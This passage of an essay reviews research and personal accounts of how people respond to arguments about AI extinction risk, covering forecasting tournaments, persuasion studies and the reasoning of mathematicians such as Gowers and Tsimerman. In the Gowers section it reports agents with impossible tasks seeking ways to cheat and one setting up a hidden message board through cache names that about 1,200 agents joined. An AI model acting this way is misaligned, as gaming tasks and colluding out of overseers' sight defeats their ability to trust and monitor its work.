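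Grace and Young also included a control. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. They may have been agreeing that AI will make music, which is hard to dispute. One participant rated a different argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Such ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument changed anyone's mind.

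The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It relied on several expert groups' median estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, which ranged from roughly 0.4% to 5%. The median participant had started at 11%, so a typical one who trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate, as a reader of AI Impacts noticed.

None of the ten real arguments is wager-style. The closest is "large impacts", the argument that AI will have very large effects and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. Unlike Pascal's wager, it uses the size of the effects as evidence that a disaster is likely.

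### Two percent or one in 30 million

In these polls, people who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, than people who chose from a row of buttons, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice on a slider. The people who used buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Young suspects that buttons marked "<1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem more acceptable.

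Ezra Karger, a forecasting researcher, describes a much larger effect in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He and his colleagues asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When they later showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million.

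With 8.2 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 164 million lives, which would justify great caution even without considering future generations. At a probability of one in 30 million, the expected loss is 273 lives, and the probability is well below the one-in-a-million threshold that Gregory Lewis set for Pascal's mugging. Depending on the questionnaire, the same people can therefore seem to have ordinary worries about extinction or to be among the hardest to persuade with an argument from vast stakes.

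The list may have lowered people's answers as arbitrarily as the percentages had raised them. When Karger's team removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. He also recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. If people's estimates are this imprecise, a rise of 1.3 points means little, and researchers will have trouble identifying doubters to study.

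### Paying people to persuade each other

Specialists and experienced forecasters should have firmer estimates. Karger's public survey grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament also produced the superforecasters' 0.38% figure that critics of extinction estimates often quote. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally reviewed other teams' conclusions.

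Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers also rewarded participants for predicting smaller disasters that might come first and for guessing what other participants would say.

At the start, the median superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap roughly halved only because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters, who were more doubtful to begin with, became slightly more so after months of contact with people who had a financial reason to persuade them.

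Karger doesn't think the fall in the experts' median forecast shows much persuasion either. He told Rodriguez and Harris that news of growing attention to AI safety may have reassured the experts, and that participants' forecasts weren't independent of each other. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts dropped out more often, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

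*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views. The organizers suggest that people looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and felt free to do so because nobody would be able to embarrass them over their forecasts for 2100. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

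The participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the reasoning by then. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread. The quality of the debate also varied. Karger recalls that an expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion went no further.

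### Eight weeks with the other side

If poor discussion was the problem, better discussion should have brought people closer together. In April and May 2023, the same institute gathered 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group consisted of eleven experts recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

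For eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not what kept them apart. The results later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). They look much like the tournament's:

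| Group | Question | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 6% | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 25% | 20% |

In 2023 each side moved toward the other by a fifth of its starting figure, which left a gap of almost 20 points. Each group had eleven people, so its median was one person's answer, and a rise of 0.02 points could reflect a single sceptic changing their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

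The participants also had to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening. Even one of the top cruxes was expected to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier.

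The two groups agreed more than their numbers for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by that year, and the median member of the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI, including huge falls in population or wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed mostly about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

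The sceptics and the concerned group also disagreed about how often AI systems would acquire goals that threaten us, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond to the danger. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them.

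The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. People who distrust such arguments are unlikely to accept a wager-style one just because the stakes are enormous. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thinks the difference may come from the positions being defended rather than from temperament. On this view, anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain in several steps why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to history.

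By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. Individual forecasters were also less accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly therefore did well in general but badly on AI. These results only test old forecasts, so they don't show whether anyone has since changed their mind about extinction.

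The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, and the collaboration ended in May 2023, so neither can show how the same people would react to the AI systems and incidents of 2025 and 2026. This gap matters because the sceptics had said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would do more to change their minds than theory would.

Both projects also measured credence, which a wager-style argument isn't meant to change. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 0.12% chance would mean an expected loss of almost 10 million people, so a sceptic could keep that estimate and still support a good deal of regulation. Karger wonders whether the two sides would have agreed on policies, such as making AI companies legally liable for harm, while still disagreeing widely about the odds. To learn whether the stakes influenced the sceptics,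 the institute would have needed to ask what they were willing to do or give up.

### An hour at Harvard and a packet of warnings

More recent studies of people with less settled views have found larger changes. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and audience questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after the event.

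People estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. This overstates how persuasive the event was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move in jumps. The average rose by 6 points. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

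| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most. The self-described experts did not move up at all, though only two of them moved down. People who have already heard an argument have presumably made any adjustment they were going to make. This could also help explain why Field's warnings to AI experts had so little effect.

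People who are new to an argument don't necessarily find its conclusion implausible. The newcomers' initial estimates were similar to everyone else's, and William James would have said that extinction by AI was a live hypothesis for anyone who chose to spend an evening hearing about it. People's initial estimates did not predict whether those estimates changed, which might seem to count against James. But someone who starts near 100% has little room to rise, and this could hide a tendency for believers to be more easily persuaded.

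Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to an author may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but it started too high to rise much.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied a less self-selected audience. Between January and May 2026 they paid Americans recruited online to read about AI, mainly to find out whether describing it in human terms changes people's opinions. It made little or no difference. To check that reading could change opinions, they gave another group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI may soon rival nuclear weapons in power. They kept the 97 people who passed a comprehension test.

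These readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society afterward. The researchers report a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning that the answers were that many times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. Readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, in the same order for everyone, so the later questions may have prompted more pessimistic answers.

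Hou and colleagues got an inconclusive result when they asked whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the closest they came to asking about the catastrophe itself. Readers' general attitude to AI clearly worsened, but it is uncertain whether they thought the catastrophe any more likely. People who dislike AI more may well support restricting it, but their worse opinion is not evidence that they weighed a small chance against a vast loss.

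Researchers get larger effects when they ask people whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. Afterward, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Grace and Young asked for a probability each time, and only one person in five raised theirs. People can easily say they are more concerned just to be polite about what they have read.

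### Extinction against present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest so far to directly testing a wager-style argument. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions, or to a control group that read nothing. The headlines covered only existential risks, only present harms or only benefits, depending on the group.

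The extinction headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, which mixed how likely a disaster is with how bad AI could be. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study, and in the later ones they also asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

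Fear of extinction doesn't seem to crowd out concern about present harms, though it might if people accepted Bostrom's arithmetic, in which almost nothing else matters. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third and largest study found no such drop.

The separate ratings of likelihood and impact are the most useful results for judging wagers. In the third study, 4,800 Americans rated existential risks as much less likely than present harms, as a doubter would, but rated the two about equally for impact. Those ratings don't support a wager on existential risks, because an outcome that is less likely and no more serious has a lower expected harm, which is a reason to put present harms first.

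Participants probably don't think misinformation matters as much as human extinction would. A scale from 1 to 10 can't show that one outcome is a million times worse than another, and someone who gives misinformation an 8 can rate extinction only two points higher. Participants may also have read "significant" as asking how much an outcome would change daily life. Even so, a wager-style argument depends on an enormous difference in stakes, and these participants showed no sign of having one in mind.

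The headlines differed in more than the size of the harm. Extinction is also stranger, more distant and harder to picture than a biased hiring program, so comparing the groups can't isolate the effect of the stakes. Hoes and Gilardi could have isolated it by giving everyone the same story, with the same stated chance of disaster, and changing only whether the disaster kills a thousand people, kills everyone, or kills everyone and also prevents ten quadrillion future lives. Nobody seems to have presented Schubert and colleagues' description of a happy future to people who think an AI catastrophe is improbable, and then asked them to do something about the risk.

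The first experiment also gave participants the chance to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, though the published article concentrates on the ratings. Signing takes a few seconds, so it would show little about willingness to make a sacrifice, but a doubter who signs because of the stakes would be closer to what Pascal had in mind than one who only changes a rating.

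## First-person accounts of being moved or put off

In 2026, the British mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to sit on the scientific advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, although he was less worried about AI causing extinction than its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and, with so much at stake, wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

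### How Gowers came to look

For a long time Gowers worried more about climate change than about AI. He knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI, but part of him resisted finding out more. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

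The stakes at first kept Gowers from looking at the arguments because he suspected they might persuade him. Pascal's prisoner, by contrast, plays cards because he doesn't care enough about his sentence. In William James's terms, a hypothesis that someone is afraid to examine is hardly dead. Gowers gives no earlier estimate of the risk, but he doesn't sound as if he found the idea absurd.

Gowers never read Singer's book. Years later he cut down on meat because of the climate, and then found that he cared more about the animals too. Pascal similarly expected that people who went to mass before they believed would come to believe. If Gowers grows more worried while serving on the panel, that may be partly because he joined it.

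The size of the stakes can't by itself explain why Gowers changed his mind when he did, because human extinction would have been just as bad in January 2025 as in 2026. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation about extinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been looking for a well-known scientist to interview him. Yudkowsky had time to explain the stakes, but Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and he doubted that it had any. The recording was never released, and Gowers thinks this is probably because his objections were too elementary to interest Yudkowsky.

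In the meantime Tsimerman, whom Gowers respects, had asked Gowers for help, and AI systems had given people new reasons to worry. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on hacking tasks. Cheung reports in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* that, according to the people who wrote the tasks, 30–40% were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent, and those with impossible tasks kept searching for ways to cheat. One discovered that it could communicate with other agents through names in a shared software cache. This grew into a message board, and about 1,200 agents ended up on it. People call the episode the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models.

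Gowers had been too lazy, he admits, to read about the incident in detail before he began his post. He had also avoided Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* until another mathematician gave him a copy at a conference dinner. He finished it within 24 hours and thought it better than he had expected. Cheung summarizes the calculation in the later part of Gowers's post as a product of three probabilities:

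P(AI has wants) × P(it wants to kill us, if it has wants) × P(it is able to, if it wants to)

Gowers now puts the first probability, that AI has wants, at "basically 100%", citing the Hugging Face incident and others like it. The formula for the risk multiplies the three probabilities and does not include the number of people who would die. If he had previously put the first probability at 20%, and the other two at 10% and 50%, his estimate of the risk would have risen from 1% to 5%.

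Part of the rise may come from a change of definition. Gowers now counts an AI as wanting something if its behavior can reasonably be seen as fulfilling aims it got from training, whether or not it feels anything. Cheung points out that any model trained to obtain a reward then wants the reward, so the first probability is close to 100% almost by definition. The argument therefore depends more on the second probability, because a program that wants a high score on a test doesn't necessarily want to kill anyone.

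Gowers says he is far too uncertain to recommend a particular view, although he repeats the calculation that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves over eight million lives. He mainly hopes that readers with the objections he once had will learn that there are answers to them.

His reading also coincided with a public alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September, when a researcher's resignation post made millions of people aware that AI specialists debate the odds of extinction. The topic became so prominent that Gowers discarded his draft and started again. He encountered the book, the incident and the alarm within a few months, and we can't tell from his account how much each contributed.

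### Tsimerman's two reasons

Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in July 2026. At a press conference afterward, he announced that he was leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he calls AI safety the most important question of our time and believes that a lab that builds AI is the best place for him to work on it.

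Gowers reports that Tsimerman left because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone and because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman predicts that AI will be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared they would be training for a career that might not exist.

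The second reason makes the first easier to act on. Tsimerman is 38 and might otherwise have had 30 years of research ahead of him. If he expects AI to take over that work in two years, he gives up only two years of research he loves by moving to AI safety. That is a fifteenth of the sacrifice, so he needs only a fifteenth of the credence to justify it, and his move is weaker evidence of how he responds to the stakes than the same move would have been in 2016.

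He also seems to take the probability of the danger seriously, as well as the outcome. He told Quanta Magazine that "the risks are super high, the stakes are super high", though he gave no figure there. His concern predates his medal, and in 2025 he and Andrew Critch wrote a paper classifying the ways in which AI might kill most or all of humanity. Someone with these beliefs can justify a change of career without a wager-style argument.

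Tsimerman may have had another motive. He says that when mathematicians are absorbed in a problem, "you just want to win". At 16 he got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and retired from competitions because he thought he could only spoil his record. He has now won the biggest prize open to him and expects machines to win the next contest, so he might have looked for something new even if he thought AI perfectly safe. That makes it hard to say how much his worry about AI influenced his decision, though it doesn't make the worry insincere.

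Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, reports that 42 mathematicians wrote to the society's president to say that the speed of AI development should worry people. Green thinks mathematicians can judge this speed without relying on AI companies, which might be exaggerating. Mathematicians are well placed to notice that AI has learned to do research mathematics, but their training gives them less of an advantage in judging whether such a system is likely to kill anyone.

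### When large numbers and old warnings put people off

The journalist Dylan Matthews had the opposite reaction to an appeal based on vast stakes. His Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) describes an effective altruism conference. Matthews considered himself an effective altruist, but it troubled him that the movement gave so much attention to AI and used Bostrom's 10⁵² possible future lives to justify it. He imagined a wizard, much like Pascal's mugger, who asks for $10 to cast a spell that will prevent human extinction.

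Matthews also objected that people were making up the probabilities. If a donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10⁴⁰, it saves a trillion of the lives in Bostrom's estimate, in expectation. If it lowers the risk by one in 10⁶⁰, it saves a hundred-millionth of a life. Nobody can tell which probability is closer to the truth, yet whether the donation is hugely valuable or worthless depends on it.

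Matthews distrusted the argument because of its enormous number, which would have supported a wizard's claims just as well. He did not dislike calculations about charity, and he had met these ideas before. A speaker who talked about people alive today and explained why the danger was likely might have persuaded him more. He kept writing about the subject, including a long article on Anthropic in 2023, but that does not show that he had become more afraid of the danger.

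Earlier warnings can have a similar effect. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, is by someone who practised hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles, then heard warnings about nuclear winter and later climate change. Having outlived several predicted catastrophes, the writer is sceptical that AI will end humanity within a decade. Such scepticism is sensible when a forecaster named a date that has passed. But outliving past warnings is weaker evidence about extinction in general, because anyone who can look back on them has survived, even when the danger was real.

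The same writer then asked an AI system how AI could cause human extinction and found several answers frighteningly plausible, but remains "not convinced (yet)". The warnings prompted some inquiry, but a list of scenarios contains no probabilities, and people may judge an outcome more likely because they can picture it, as Risen and Gilovich found with bad luck.

Some readers are put off by who is giving the warning. In The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can't forget that the book comes from the community that produced Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. That thought experiment is also a threat with vast stakes. The critic also argues that much of the book's case makes sense only if AI systems become conscious, which resembles the objection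 about wants that Gowers made in 2025 and later gave up.

People can also be persuaded and then change their minds. Shapira says in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that Zack Korman, who works in cybersecurity, was reading Bostrom at Oxford and worrying about AI catastrophe as early as 2016. Korman now thinks extinction is less likely, because he expects that AI will cause lesser disasters first and that people will have time to learn from them and stop it. He hasn't decided that extinction would be less terrible than he thought.

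### Accepting the wager and taking it

Documented cases of people who took up a religion because of Pascal's wager seem to be rare. The best known is the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory. He astonished friends who had known him as an agnostic when he called for a Catholic priest while dying of cancer in the 1950s. According to his biographer Norman Macrae, he said that so long as eternal damnation is possible for nonbelievers, it is more logical to be a believer at the end.

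But von Neumann may not have found God improbable. He had been nominally Catholic since around his first marriage, and he reportedly told his mother that there probably had to be a God, because many things were easier to explain if there was. He also had little to lose, since he had only weeks or months left to observe the faith, rather than the lifetime Pascal asks for. The priest recalled that he remained terrified of death, so the wager changed his behavior without giving him much confidence in the outcome.

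A recent defender of the argument has not gone even that far. The blog post *Pascal's Wager Is A Good Argument* supposes that a reader gives Christianity one chance in 30,000, and that if it is true, believing in it has a 10% chance of improving one's eternity. Becoming a Christian then has a

1/30,000 × 1/10 = 1/300,000

chance of an infinite benefit. The blogger notes that a career which lowered the risk of the world ending by that much would seem valuable even to an atheist. Readers who can't convince themselves could still raise their children in the likeliest religion. But the blogger admits to not having taken the wager, and attributes this largely to "my own psychological defects".

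The blogger also reports an extreme aversion to the argument and a desire to disprove it, and blames the human tendency to round small risks down to zero and to misjudge large numbers. For example, people will pay the same amount to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. This may be right, but people can also hesitate because they don't really believe the probability they wrote down, or because they suspect a mistake they can't find. One reader asks why the blogger doesn't try harder to spread the religion most likely to be true, if the benefit is infinite.

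Looking at whether people take smaller steps would help separate these explanations. The post recommends reading a religion's best advocates, praying, and going to services, all of which are much easier than converting. Someone who did these things but went no further might be finding the full commitment too hard, while someone who accepted the argument and did none of them would be responding much as Pascal's unbeliever does at first, by agreeing that the reasoning is sound but changing nothing.

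*AI might kill everyone*, apparently by the same blogger, puts the chance of catastrophe at a few percent and urges readers to donate money to reduce the dangers of AI and to consider changing careers. A 3% chance is 9,000 times the chance of heaven in the other calculation, and donating demands far less of a person than adopting a new religion. If the same blogger did write both posts, the finite but much likelier danger led to a request for donations, while the infinite reward led only to an essay. One reader disputes the odds and puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in 10 million, noting that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years.

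### Whose stories get told

People who hear an argument once, shrug and forget it seldom write about it. Suppose that 1,000 people hear the wager and it moves ten of them. If half of those ten publish an account, and only one in a thousand of the others does, readers will find five stories of persuasion and about one of indifference. They could easily conclude that the wager usually persuades people, although it failed to move 99% of them. Matthews and the other critics don't correct this impression, because they were interested or annoyed enough to write.

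People who write these accounts had usually agreed to listen first. Gowers spent three hours with Yudkowsky before doing any serious reading, and then accepted a place on a panel. Most people who think extinction by AI is nonsense would decline both the conversation and the panel.

Imperfect memory also makes these accounts less reliable. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers warns that his story about trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at around the age of 11 is a reconstruction from a few traces of memory. His account of the past two years is much fresher, but he says that there too he finds it hard to separate his own thoughts from what he has read. He may find it just as hard to say whether the stakes, a colleague's request or a summer of alarming news made him start reading. If anyone still has the recording from January 2025, it would show what he thought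 before any of that happened.
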